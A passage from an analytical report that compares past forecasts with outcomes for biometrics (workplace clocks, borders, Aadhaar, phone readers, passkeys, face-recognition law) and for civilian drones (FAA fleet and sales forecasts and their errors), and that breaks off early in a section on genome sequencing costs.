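In the business story, a memo to the managers of a supermarket chain, staff clock in with a hand reader. This was right in substance, since fingerprint and face clocks became common enough to lead to a long series of lawsuits in Illinois. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using such clocks for more than 2,000 employees. The chain's purchasing managers approve large payments with biometrics registered at a bank branch. This was partly right, because bank customers now commonly approve payments with a finger or face, but they do so on their own phones.

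In the memo, shoppers also enroll their faces and voices at the store, and managers plan to share the database with cinemas and other local firms. This prediction for 2015 was wrong. An American company, Pay By Touch, had already tried something similar, letting supermarket customers pay with a fingerprint held in a central database, and it shut the service down in 2008. The researchers did foresee customers' objections. Their fictional shoppers complain about profiling and delays and see little benefit beyond a discount.

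In the hospital story, staff open the medicine store with an iris reader and a smart card. Many American hospitals do use biometrics to control access to drugs, but usually with a fingerprint reader on a locked cabinet. Nurses in the story also try to check each patient's fingerprint before giving medicine, but bandaged hands and the risk of infection make this impractical, and the hospital switches to radio tags. Real hospitals mostly chose barcoded wristbands, so the researchers were right that fingerprint checks would not work at the bedside. They also imagined maternity wards using a DNA register to match mothers with babies, but wristbands and electronic tags remained the usual method.

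In the researchers' story, a family passes a face check at the border in Beijing, in a booth with controlled lighting much like a modern passport gate. The story was wrong that a Thai visa would depend on an iris scan and a Chinese visa on a DNA sample. China instead began taking fingerprints from foreign visitors in 2017. The grandfather complains that officials used to wave everyone through and that the queues have grown. The researchers were right about the queues, as European travellers found in 2026.

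Five of these nine items are right, compared with none of the eight in the diary. Nine selected items can't prove a rule, but the difference makes sense. An employer, hospital or border agency can install a reader and tell people to use it, while a family would have had to buy a special cooker, car and game and enrol everybody on each one. The researchers partly anticipated this problem, since Constantin's grandmother refuses to enrol on the cooker because it is "just one system too many".

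### Fifty-eight other studies

The emphasis on government and security was typical of the period. *The Uncertainty of Identification & Authentication* (Boone, Huang et al., 2009), written at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, reviewed 58 foresight studies of biometrics for the years 2010 to 2020. For each study, it recorded what the writers expected to drive the technology and how warmly they expected the public to receive it.

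Security concerns appeared as a driver in 76% of the studies, privacy concerns in 48% and demand for convenience in 37%. In 84% of the studies, the writers expected the public to have a negative or neutral view of biometrics. The reviewers concluded that a future driven by security was the most probable and one driven by convenience the least probable.

The review treated a finding as more reliable the more often it turned up. That is reasonable if the 58 groups worked independently and used different evidence. But interest in biometrics became mainstream only in 2001, and most of the writers had the same terrorist attacks in mind, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

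Boone and colleagues suspected that the result might reflect a bias towards security in studies commissioned after the attacks, and they saw potential for a sizeable commercial boom. They describe such a boom in one of their three scenarios, "Shedding the Security Blanket", in which Western countries face no direct threat, the public becomes less concerned with security, and products designed for convenience improve the technology's image.

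Biometrics did boom four years after the review, but without the calm that the scenario assumed. Phone makers were adding fingerprint readers through 2015 and 2016, when Islamic State attacked Paris and Brussels. The public mood about terrorism apparently had little effect on people's willingness to unlock their phones with a fingerprint.

In defence of the 58 studies, security and convenience overlap. A fingerprint lock protects a phone from thieves and saves its owner from typing a code, so the reviewers would have counted it as a hybrid of the two. They found that five of the seven emerging commercial applications in the studies were such hybrids. The consensus was wrong mainly about whether security or convenience would persuade people to use them.

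### State schemes and school canteens

Governments fulfilled the first part of the forecast roughly on schedule. EU countries had to put a face image in new passports from August 2006 and fingerprints from June 2009. More than 140 states now issue passports with a chip that holds the owner's photograph. In 2007 Australia and Portugal opened automated gates that compare the traveller's face with the photograph on the chip, and Britain began testing them in 2008. Iris recognition, which the researchers rated far more accurate than face recognition, became less common at airports, and Britain closed its iris gates in 2013.

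Face recognition prevailed over other biometrics partly because its accuracy improved. In the 2002 tests that the researchers relied on, the best systems, when set to admit 1% of impostors, failed to recognise 10% of genuine users indoors and about half outdoors. The researchers predicted improvement, and by 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software missed the right person in 0.2% of searches through a database of more than 26 million photographs, compared with 4% in 2014.

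The EU's largest biometric border scheme, the Entry/Exit System (EES), began much later, in October 2025. It records the face and fingerprints of non-EU visitors on short stays and operates in 29 countries. It had logged more than 160 million entries and exits by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026). Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026) reported that the total had reached 210 million by late September, with 70,000 people refused. The totals count crossings, so the number of people is smaller.

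The EES rollout was rough. Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities had to switch the system off when too many passengers arrived, and then could not collect biometrics. Rowland (2026) reported in *France-UK travel* that travellers at Dover, Eurotunnel and Eurostar were still crossing without giving biometrics in the summer of 2026, because the registration kiosks would not be ready before September. In 2005 the researchers had urged large trials on ordinary travellers, warning that data from frequent-flyer schemes would hide the difficulties because members knew how to use the machines.

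The largest biometric scheme is India's Aadhaar, which is used within the country rather than at the border. It began issuing numbers in 2010 and gives each resident a twelve-digit number tied to ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph. It reached one billion people in 2016 and covers more than 1.3 billion today. Officials use it to check who is entitled to subsidised food and other benefits, and banks and phone companies soon used it too. The phone company Jio signed up 100 million customers in about six months from September 2016, largely by checking their identity against Aadhaar.

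India's biometric ID system, Aadhaar, is the closest match to the diffusion effect anywhere. The large difference is that many Indians enrolled because they needed rations, a bank account or a phone number, whether or not they had come to like biometrics. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and tax but stopped private companies from demanding it. The next year Parliament allowed banks and phone companies to use it for customers who chose to provide it.

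Aadhaar also had the kind of errors that the European researchers had warned about. They had estimated that 5% of people could not give a readable fingerprint, and wanted every system to have a dignified fallback. India's official *Economic Survey* for 2016–17 cited estimated authentication failure rates of 6% in Gujarat, 37% in Rajasthan and 49% in Jharkhand, and a failed check could leave a family without its grain.

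British schools adopted fingerprint systems for lunch payments and library loans without waiting for biometrics to be introduced at borders. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimated that about 40% of secondary schools were using biometrics in 2012–13, and that nearly a third of these had not consulted parents first. Since September 2013, schools in England and Wales have needed a parent's written consent and must accept a child's refusal. Face recognition met more resistance. In October 2021, nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, started using it to take lunch payments, and the council suspended it within days.

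### Phones, payments and passkeys

Phones with fingerprint readers were on sale for years before they became popular. Motorola sold one in the United States in 2011, but it attracted little attention. In September 2013 Apple put a reader into the home button of the iPhone 5s, which owners already pressed to wake the phone, so the check added almost no effort. In April 2016 Apple said that 89% of customers with a suitable device used the reader, and that the average iPhone user unlocked the phone 80 times a day. Face recognition followed on the iPhone X in November 2017, and Android phone makers offered both fingerprint and face recognition.

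The phone stores the biometric template in a protected part of its processor, which compares each new sample with it. Apps receive only the result of the match. Apple let other companies' apps use the fingerprint check in 2014 and launched its own payment service that October. A bank could then offer a biometric login without buying readers, enrolling customers or protecting a database of fingerprints. This removed every obstacle that the supermarket managers face in the 2005 story, because customers had already bought the equipment and enrolled once.

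The researchers had come close to this design. They described a smart card that would contain the reader, the template and the matching software, send out only a yes or no, and leave the user in full control. They expected it to become possible in the near future, but did not connect it with the phone. Keeping the template with the user avoids the risk of mass theft, which is serious because people cannot replace their fingerprints. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel agency.

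Passkeys, which large technology companies began promoting in 2022, extend the method to websites. The user's device creates a pair of cryptographic keys and gives the website only the public one. To log in, the user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, a face or the device's PIN, and the website receives proof that the device holds the right key. *Singapore expands Singpass passkeys to Android users* (Liang, 2026) reports that the number of passkeys worldwide has passed five billion. There are far fewer users, because each account needs its own passkey and one person may have dozens. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that passkey logins had doubled in data from Dashlane, a password manager, but that adoption was still slower than hoped.

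Governments are now following the phone makers. Singapore offers passkeys for Singpass, its national digital identity, and in September 2026 Britain began adding them to GOV.UK One Login, which has more than 23 million users, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*. Citizens learned to use biometrics on their own devices before these public services adopted passkeys, the reverse of the order expected under the diffusion effect.

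### The law on face recognition

In 2005 the researchers thought that existing European law would not hinder biometrics but contained almost nothing specific about them. They expected wide use to require new legislation, and recommended rules to forbid certain uses outright and to govern how organisations handle the data when a use is allowed.

European law now restricts some uses of biometrics and bans others. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has let organisations process biometric data to identify people only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned companies from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bars police from using live face recognition to identify people in public, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist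 attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.

Elsewhere the limits are patchier. The United States has no general federal law on face recognition. Illinois has required consent since 2008 and lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2019. In Britain, the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, but police forces have continued to use live face recognition. Since June 2025, Chinese rules have barred businesses from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when other methods would work.

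None of these limits stops a person from unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint. Legislators have mainly restricted systems that identify people without their cooperation or store their data centrally. The researchers had singled out such systems as a danger, citing the anger in 2001 when police in Tampa scanned the faces of the Super Bowl crowd.

### Border habit or convenience?

American evidence counts against the diffusion effect, although the order of events fits it, since biometric passports came in 2006 and the iPhone's fingerprint reader in 2013. If border checks had prepared people for the phone, those who had never been through such checks should have been slower to accept it. Little more than a third of Americans had a valid passport in 2013, and border officers took fingerprints from returning citizens only if they had joined a voluntary scheme. Most American iPhone owners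 therefore can't have learned to trust fingerprint readers at a border, yet nearly everyone with the reader was using it by 2016.

People also get far more practice with phone biometrics than with biometric border checks. Someone who passes ten border checks a year will have passed 500 after fifty years. A phone owner who unlocks their phone 80 times a day reaches 500 in less than a week.

In 2015 Alexander De Luca and colleagues surveyed 383 people about why they did or did not use fingerprint or face unlocking on their phones. Ease of use was among the main reasons for both users and non-users, and privacy and trust were among the least important. The sample came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so it probably overrepresents people comfortable with technology. The survey also doesn't show whether it mattered that the phones stored the fingerprint or face template on the device.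 Users may have ignored privacy because they were indifferent to it, or because this design had already dealt with the worst risk.

Getting used to face checks at airports does not seem to have made people in Britain accept them in shops. In 2019, eleven years after Britain introduced passport gates, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed 4,109 adults. About half supported face recognition in place of passports at airports, and slightly more supported it for unlocking phones, but about three-quarters were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers. People seem to judge each use by its purpose and by who controls the data, as the fictional supermarket's customers did.

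Border checks do not reliably create goodwill either. Euronews' *Entry-Exit System could be a nightmare for Europe's summer travellers* (2026), for example, presented the European scheme as a burden on holidaymakers. This evidence comes too late to explain what happened in 2013, but it weakens the general claim that compulsory use leads people to value a technology.

No survey has followed the same people from their first biometric border check to their first phone with a biometric reader, so getting used to border checks may have contributed slightly to the spread of biometrics. The evidence makes it unlikely that this was the main cause outside India. In India, the state's power to require enrolment explains the spread better than growing acceptance does.

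### The scores and the case for the forecasters

These verdicts are judgements on the evidence above.

| Forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion effect (2005) | Right | Cannot be scored | Partly right | Partly right | Right |
| Majority view of the 58 studies (to 2009) | Right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Wrong | Partly right |

The Joint Research Centre's researchers gave no adoption rates. Biometrics had entered ordinary life by their date of 2015, but mostly through phones and with few of the uses described in the diary. They were right about the route in that governments were the first to deploy biometrics on a very large scale and commercial use followed. Their explanation of how one led to the other is poorly supported, and would be wrong if scored alone. Their verdict on consequences rests on the need for new law, the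 weakness of central databases and the trouble with fallbacks. The 58 studies are partly right on consequences because the public remained cool towards surveillance, though it welcomed the phone.

Defenders of the forecast can fairly say that it got the direction right when that was far from obvious. In 2005 consumer uptake was slow and people still associated fingerprints with the police, but the researchers told legislators to prepare for biometrics in private life. For a parliament deciding whether to write data protection rules, it mattered little whether people would first get used to biometrics at airports or on their phones. The researchers didn't predict that biometrics would become a person's only form of identification, an idea that RAND's researchers rated separately a year later, and they insisted throughout that the technology would make mistakes.

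How biometrics spread mattered more to anyone who followed the advice on industry. The researchers saw passports as Europe's chance to build a strong biometrics sector, with governments as the first big customers. The mass market went instead to phone makers in the United States and Asia, who chose the sensors and set the terms on which banks and governments could use them.

Another version of the diffusion effect concerns research money rather than public habits. The US Department of Defense began funding and testing face recognition in 1993. The programme ended in 1997 with only laboratory prototypes, but 24 commercial systems were available by the end of the decade. AuthenTec, which Apple bought in 2012 for its fingerprint technology, grew out of the defence contractor Harris. The evidence here is also mixed, because the depth-sensing camera in Apple's face recognition came from another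 purchase, PrimeSense, whose sensors first reached the public in a video game accessory.

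## How accurate were forecasts of civilian drones?

The biometrics reports gave almost no figures for how many people would use the technology, so their scores rest mainly on the uses and routes they predicted. Drone forecasts can be tested on numbers, because every edition of the FAA's yearly *Aerospace Forecast* since 2016 has predicted how many drones Americans will buy or own, usually five years ahead. The FAA also writes the rules for flying drones, so it partly controlled the market it was forecasting.

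Most civilian drones are small battery-powered aircraft with several rotors and a camera. Officials call them unmanned aircraft systems, or UAS. The FAA separates hobby drones from commercial ones, a category that also includes many police and fire department drones. Since December 2015, hobbyists with drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms) have had to register. Online registration for commercial drones opened in April 2016. Hobbyists register once for all their drones, but businesses must register each aircraft.

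### From 25,000 to seven million

Garvey and Salerno recall in *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030* that around 2011 the FAA forecast 25,000 small drones in American airspace by 2020 and 30,000 by 2030. By the end of 2020, owners had registered 488,043 commercial drones, almost twenty times the forecast. The forecasters had almost no data. Businesses needed special permission to fly a drone, nobody kept a list of hobbyists, and DJI's Phantom, the first popular camera drone sold ready to fly, came out two years later. RAND's researchers had also treated commercial drones as a niche.

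In March 2016 the FAA published much larger numbers. It predicted that hobbyists would buy 1.9 million drones that year and up to 4.3 million in 2020, and that commercial sales would rise from 600,000 to 2.7 million over the same period, according to General Aviation News' *FAA releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast* (2016). These were annual sales, as the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2016) correctly reported. Crowe (2016) mistook them for the number of drones in the sky in *7 Million Drones Will Fly Over US in 2020, Says FAA*.

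Registrations give a rough check on sales. Owners registered about 94,000 new commercial drones in 2020, according to the FAA's 2021 edition, while the forecast of 2.7 million was about 29 times that number. About 149,000 new hobbyists also registered. At the FAA's estimate of almost 1.3 drones each, they owned roughly 190,000, but the forecast was 4.3 million. Actual sales were higher than these figures because some buyers never registered and the lightest drones were exempt. But nearly all drones sold in the United States come from abroad, and importers declared only about a million in 2023, the highest year in customs records, which start in 2022. That figure includes the lightest drones, but not those that customs classes as toys.

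The 2016 edition also contained a much better forecast. The FAA and Teal Group, a consultancy, expected the fleet to grow from 32,800 drones in 2016 to 542,500 in 2020, as Aviation Today (2016) reported. The starting figure can only refer to commercial drones, because owners had registered about 410,000 times by mid-March, almost all as hobbyists. The forecast for 2020 was 11% too high. It also contradicted the sales forecast. If businesses bought 2.7 million drones a year and owned 542,500, the average drone would last about ten weeks. FAA surveys now suggest that drones last about three years.

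### The forecasts as a series

The outcomes below are cumulative registrations, except in the rows on sales. The FAA measured the fleet this way for most of the period. For hobbyists, it multiplies the number of registered owners by the estimated number of drones per owner. The commercial totals for 2021 and 2022 come from subtracting later registrations from the 2023 total.

| Edition | Forecast | Unit | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
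|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | 25,000 small drones in 2020 | Drones in operation | 488,043 (commercial only) | 0.05 |
| 2016 | 4.3 million hobby drones in 2020 | Yearly sales | About 190,000 | 23 |
| 2016 | 2.7 million commercial drones in 2020 | Yearly sales | About 94,000 | 29 |
| 2016 | 542,500 commercial drones in 2020 | Fleet | 488,043 | 1.1 |
| 2017 | 3.5 million hobby drones in 2021 | Fleet | 1.58 million | 2.2 |
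| 2017 | 442,000 commercial drones in 2021 | Fleet | About 622,000 | 0.71 |
| 2018 | 2.4 million hobby drones in 2022 | Fleet | 1.69 million | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 158,900 commercial drones in 2018 | Fleet | 277,386 | 0.57 |
| 2018 | 451,800 commercial drones in 2022 | Fleet | About 727,000 | 0.62 |
| 2019 | 1.4 million hobby drones in 2023 | Fleet | 1.78 million | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 835,211 commercial drones in 2023 | Fleet | 842,460 | 0.99 |
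| 2020 | 828,337 commercial drones in 2024 | Fleet | 966,000 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | 835,000 commercial drones in 2025 | Fleet | 1,074,451 | 0.78 |
| 2026 | 540,845 commercial drones in 2030 | Active fleet | Due in 2030 | – |

The FAA quickly cut its forecasts of hobby drone growth. UAS Vision's *FAA Forecasts Growth of Commercial and Hobbyist UAS* gives the 2017 forecast as 26.4% a year. The forecast fell to about 16% in 2018, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and to 2.2% in 2019, according to the FAA's own summary. The 2019 hobby forecast was too low. Meanwhile, the FAA almost doubled its five-year commercial forecast between 2018 and 2019.

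### Why the numbers swung

In 2016 the FAA's forecasters had three months of hobby registrations and relied on Teal Group's view of the market. From 2017 they extended the trend in registrations, with only one or two years of data. By the 2018 edition they were publishing low, base and high cases (McNabb, 2018, *The FAA's New Aerospace Forecast*). They also drew on industry forecasts, expert workshops and an owner survey, and later fitted a statistical model to monthly registrations.

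The commercial forecasts are easier to understand as monthly registrations. The forecast pace in the table below is the growth the FAA expected over five years, divided by 60.

| Edition | Recent pace | Forecast pace | Actual pace over the five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,600 | 5,700 | 10,300 |
| 2019 | 14,600 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| 2020 | 10,100 | 7,400 | 9,700 |
| 2021 | 7,850 | 5,800 | 9,800 |

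In 2018 the forecasters had data only from the registry's slow first 21 months, and registrations then tripled. A year later they had data from one exceptionally busy year and assumed that the pace would fall by about a third, which was almost exactly right. They assumed similar declines in 2020 and 2021, after registrations had already slowed, and their forecasts were too low both times. The actual five-year average stayed close to 10,000 registrations a month throughout.

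A simple baseline is to assume that registrations continue at their average monthly pace since the registry opened. For the 2018 edition, this gives 0.59 of the actual total, about as inaccurate as the FAA's 0.62. For the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions, it gives 0.93. The FAA's forecast was more accurate than the baseline in the 2019 edition and less accurate in the 2020 and 2021 editions.

The forecasters kept expecting a slowdown because they treated the cumulative total like an S-curve that would level off. In the 2019 edition, as the pilots' association AOPA quotes it, they wrote that growth would slow as the total became larger, and in percentage terms it did. But a cumulative count of registrations can't level off while owners replace lost and broken drones. If 350,000 businesses each keep one drone and replace it every three years, the fleet doesn't grow, yet the registry gains about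 117,000 entries a year, or 9,700 a month, which is very close to the actual pace.

### The FAA's own error figures

In 2019 the FAA admitted that its forecast for commercial drones in 2018 had fallen short "by almost 80 percent", as quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *FAA predicts commercial UAS fleet will triple over next five years* (2019). The agency had forecast 158,900 drones, and the actual number was 277,386. That is 75% above the forecast, and the forecast was 43% below the actual number, so neither calculation gives 80%.

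Later editions of the FAA's forecast have smaller errors, but the FAA did not calculate those errors consistently. For 2020, it reported that its forecast was 3.7% too low for hobby drones and 3.7% too high for commercial ones. It divided the hobby error by the actual figure and the commercial error by the forecast. Dividing both by the actual figure raises the commercial error only to 3.8%, but the choice of divisor matters a lot when errors are large, as in 2018.

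The cumulative total also makes one-year errors look small, because most of the drones in it were registered before the forecast year began. In its 2024 edition, the FAA reported that its forecast of the 2023 commercial total was 4.4% too low, an error "within the bounds of reasonableness". But about 727,000 of the 842,460 drones were already registered at the start of the year. The FAA had expected about 78,500 new registrations and owners made about 115,500, so its forecast of new registrations was 32% too low.

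### Registered or still flying?

Registrations last three years. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement that hobbyists register in May 2017, Congress restored it that December, and the FAA extended existing registrations to December 2020. About 800,000 registrations then came up for renewal at once, and most lapsed. In the 2022 edition of its forecast, the FAA began separating the total ever registered from what it calls the effective or active fleet.

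The agency adds up daily gains and losses. A new registration counts as plus one, a cancelled or expired one as minus one, and a renewal after expiry as plus one. A renewal before expiry counts as zero, because the drone or owner was already in the total. In the FAA's *Emerging Aviation Entrants*, a supplement to the 2024 edition, the worked example for hobbyists is 9 August 2023:

198 new + 37 renewed late − 377 expired − 9 cancelled = −151

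According to the FAA's 2023 edition and the previous one, there was a gain of 48 on the same date in 2021 and a loss of 12 in 2022. The cumulative hobby count rose on all three days.

Using the active fleet changes the verdict on the later forecasts from too low to far too high.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Ever registered | Ratio | Active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, 2023 | 835,211 | 842,460 | 0.99 | 361,000 | 2.3 |
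| Commercial, 2024 | 828,337 | 966,000 | 0.86 | 388,000 | 2.1 |
| Commercial, 2025 | 835,000 | 1,074,451 | 0.78 | 424,516 | 2.0 |
| Hobby, 2023 | 1.4 million | 1.78 million | 0.79 | 557,300 | 2.5 |
| Hobby, 2024 | 1.48 million | 1.87 million | 0.79 | 455,106 | 3.3 |

The 2019 forecast for 2023 is therefore the FAA's best or one of its worst, depending on whether the count is cumulative or includes only active drones. The forecasters said they were extending a cumulative total, but the FAA's announcement was about the "fleet", which an official would take to mean aircraft people still have. By that measure, assuming that the 2018 figure of 277,386 drones would not change would have come closer to the 361,000 active in 2023 than the FAA's forecast did. For 2025, even the low case in the 2021 edition, 614,000, was 45% too high.

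The active count is also imperfect, because some people keep flying after a registration lapses and others register a drone but hardly use it. In the FAA's survey for 2025, 65.5% of people on the commercial register had made at least one non-recreational flight that year, 26.7% had flown only for fun and 7.8% had not flown at all. A year earlier, according to the FAA's 2025 edition, the average was 75 non-recreational flights but the median was two, so a few busy operators did most of this flying.

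The FAA's *2019-2039 Aerospace Forecast* predicted almost 350,000 certified commercial drone pilots by 2023. The actual figure was 368,883, so the forecast was only 5% too low, but the actual figure again counts every certificate ever issued rather than active pilots.

### The 2026 edition

In its forecast for fiscal years 2026 to 2046, the FAA made the active fleet its base case. It counted 424,516 commercial drones at the end of 2025 and forecast 540,845 for the end of 2030, with a low case of 470,039. The high case of 1,491,153 keeps the old method and assumes that no drones are retired.

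The forecast for 2029 fell from 1.18 million in the 2025 edition to 525,422 in the 2026 edition because the definition changed. The like-for-like forecast rose by 27%, from 413,000 in the 2025 edition's low case, which already used the active fleet.

Some of the new arithmetic is wrong. The low case grows by 2.1% a year, not the 3.0% the FAA reports. The hobby estimate has a bigger error. The FAA reported a fleet of 1.59 million drones, but it counted 296,277 registered hobbyists with an average of 2.8 drones each and 26,802 with an average of 5.0, which gives 0.96 million. The forecast table starts from 1.55 million. The FAA does warn that the true fleet could be much larger or smaller, and its low and high estimates for 2025 are 0.41 and 1.93 million.

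The number of hobbyists is more certain. About 323,000 people, or roughly one American in a thousand, held a valid registration in 2025, and more hobbyists left the register that year than joined it. The forecasters expect the decline to end in 2027. They attribute part of it to people who took up flying during the pandemic and lost interest, but say that tastes may have changed permanently.

The commercial forecast is also threatened by a fall in imports, which dropped by nearly three-quarters in 2025 as federal policy pushed buyers away from Chinese suppliers. The FAA gives the year's imports of small drones as 42,000 in one place and 85,500 in another. Owners registered about 126,000 new commercial drones that year, so many of these must have come from sellers' stocks or American factories, or already belonged to their owners. The forecast depends on new registrations declining only slowly.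 If sellers were running down their stocks, the forecast is probably too high.

### Photographers, farmers, police and parcels

In *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States* (2013), written for the industry association AUVSI, Darryl Jenkins and Bijan Vasigh forecast that farming and public safety would make up about 90% of the known potential market for drones. They listed film-making and aerial imaging among the smaller uses.

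Photography was by far the most common use of commercial drones. General photography and real estate accounted for 82% of the 733,170 commercial drones in Teal Group's figures for 2023, which the FAA published in its 2024 edition. Farming had 5.9%, construction 4.0% and delivery 0.07%, or 500 drones. The total is about twice the active fleet, so the shares are more useful than the counts. An estate agent could buy a camera drone for about $1,500, use it the same week and show the pictures to customers who already expected photographs.

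Jenkins and Vasigh measured the market in money, and farm drones can be expensive. The FAA put the average price in 2023 at $30,000 for a professional drone and $1,500 for a consumer model. If every farm drone was professional and every other drone a consumer model, farming would account for a little over half of the fleet's value. Even under that extreme assumption, farming falls far short of the forecast, unless public safety, which Teal Group's commercial table leaves out, was a very large market.

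Farmers adopted large spraying drones, which most forecasters of small drones weren't counting. Sprayers that weigh more than 55 pounds with a full tank need an individual exemption from the FAA. Of the 1,114 new exemptions in 2024, 1,079 were for farming. New registrations of large spraying drones then fell from 1,432 in 2024 to 592 in 2025, while registrations of other large drones tripled. Demand has been much stronger in Asia. DJI, the largest manufacturer, said about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024.

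More police departments use drones than these totals suggest, because each needs only a few. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has counted about 1,500 American police departments with drones, or roughly one in twelve. Some now send a drone ahead of officers to emergency calls, as Chula Vista, California, began doing in 2018. In the FAA's 2025 survey, emergency organisations most often named search and rescue, training, tactical support and natural disasters as uses for drones.

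Drone parcel delivery began later than Amazon had suggested and is still available only in some areas. Jeff Bezos said in December 2013 that Amazon might deliver by drone in four or five years, but its first regular American deliveries began in December 2022, in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. In June 2025 Walmart and Wing, a sister company of Google, announced they would extend drone delivery to 100 more stores. Counting drones understates the number of deliveries, since one drone can make many trips a day, but most Americans have still never received a parcel by drone.

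European planners expected delivery to play a larger role. In its *European Drones Outlook Study* (2016), the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, forecast around 400,000 drones in commercial and government service by 2050, with more than 100,000 used for farming and nearly 100,000 for delivery. It is too early to score this forecast on extent of use, but the American figures for 2023 make the delivery share look optimistic.

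The verdicts below are judgements. The FAA predicted quantities and said little about who would adopt drones first or what the effects would be, so most of its entries in the last two columns are blank.

| Forecast | Use | Extent | Timing | Route | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, about 2011, for 2020 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| FAA sales, 2016, for 2020 | Right | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
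| FAA commercial fleet, 2018, for 2022 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| FAA commercial fleet, 2019, for 2023 | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| AUVSI, 2013, to 2025 | Right | Cannot be scored | Partly right | Wrong | Cannot be scored |

Sales never came near the 2016 forecast, so its error can't be measured in years. The 2018 forecast for 2022 was more than two years late, since commercial registrations passed the forecast figure of 451,800 in the second half of 2020. The timing of AUVSI's forecast is judged by its assumption that drones would gain general access to American airspace in 2015. They gained limited access about a year later. There is no official count to check its forecast of more than 100,000 jobs by 2025.

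### Errors about demand, errors about rules

The FAA's 2016 forecast of drone sales was far too high because it overestimated demand. Forecasters often blame regulation when a market disappoints them, but the FAA had largely predicted the rules correctly. Its 2016 press release, which the hobbyist site DIY Drones reprinted, assumed that for five years pilots would fly by day, keep the drone in sight and control only one at a time. Part 107, the rule for small commercial drones, took effect in August 2016 with those limits. Pilots who pass a written test can fly under it without asking for permission each time, except near airports.

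The forecasters also underestimated demand in 2018. They assumed that limits on drone use would stay the same and thought that looser limits could bring faster growth, but registrations grew two and a half times within the year under the existing rules. By December 2018 the FAA had granted just over 2,100 waivers from Part 107, fewer than one for every hundred registered commercial drones. It had also made airspace near airports easier to use by issuing over 47,000 automatic approvals, but most owners who answered its survey flew where they needed no approval.

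Looser rules did not bring an obvious surge in commercial drone registrations. From April 2021, pilots could fly at night, and over people in some circumstances, without a waiver. Registrations averaged about 11,200 a month in 2021 and 8,750 a month in 2022. The pandemic distorted both years, so the looser rules may still have had a modest effect.

Delivery and long-distance inspection make little commercial sense unless drones can fly beyond the pilot's sight. A company that wants to fly this way needs a waiver, an exemption or an airline-style certificate, and must make its own safety case. In its 2025 edition, the FAA noted that exemptions for large farm drones had become routine, while those for delivery and long-range inspection had slowed. A forecaster could therefore be right about what customers wanted and still be years early. Rules can't fully explain the delay, however, because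 delivery drones also have to compete with vans that carry a hundred parcels on one trip.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The 2026 edition of the forecast leaves it out because the forecasters ignore proposed rules until they are final. They note that some operators of large drones may be postponing their applications until permanent rules arrive. They still expect the fleet of large drones to grow from about 8,300 in 2025 to 55,509 in 2030, or 46% a year, though they allow for a temporary slowdown.

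## Did genomics reach everyday medicine when reports said it would?

Genomics, the study of an organism's whole DNA, had to go through more steps than drones to reach daily life, although its machines improved much faster. An estate agent can use drone pictures straight away, but a genetic test result is of little use until researchers have shown what to do about it, and the patient usually needs a doctor who knows this.

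A person inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, and each copy has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, called bases. Genes are the stretches that hold the instructions for making proteins. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its bases. From 1988 on, officials and their advisers forecast what sequencing would cost, how tests for single-gene diseases would spread, whether DNA would predict common illnesses such as heart disease, and whether doctors would choose drugs to suit a patient's genes.

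### The price of a genome

When OTA's analysts drew up a budget for Congress in 1988, experts' estimates of the cost of sequencing one base ranged from a few cents to several dollars. The analysts assumed 20 cents and warned that this could be far too high or far too low. At that price, sequencing a whole genome, with every base read three times to catch mistakes, would have cost $1.8 billion. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which ran much of the American work, estimates that sequencing the first genome cost about $450 million worldwide, excluding the earlier mapping. The whole American programme took about 13 years and $2.7 billion, compared with a plan of 15 years and $3 billion.

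NHGRI has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since 2001, when a genome cost about $95 million. The steep fall began in January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read millions of short fragments at once, using the finished genome as a guide to put them in order. The cost then halved roughly every six months until early 2012, when it was under $8,000. It fell below $1,500 in late 2015, and DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives about $500 for 2022, so over that period it halved only about every four years. If it had halved every two years from 2001, as the price of computing power roughly does, a genome would still have cost about $74,000 in 2022.

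| Forecast | Price named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OTA's budget assumption, 1988 | $1.8 billion at 20 cents a base | About $450 million by 2003 |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 2004 | $100,000 within about five years | Reached in 2009 |
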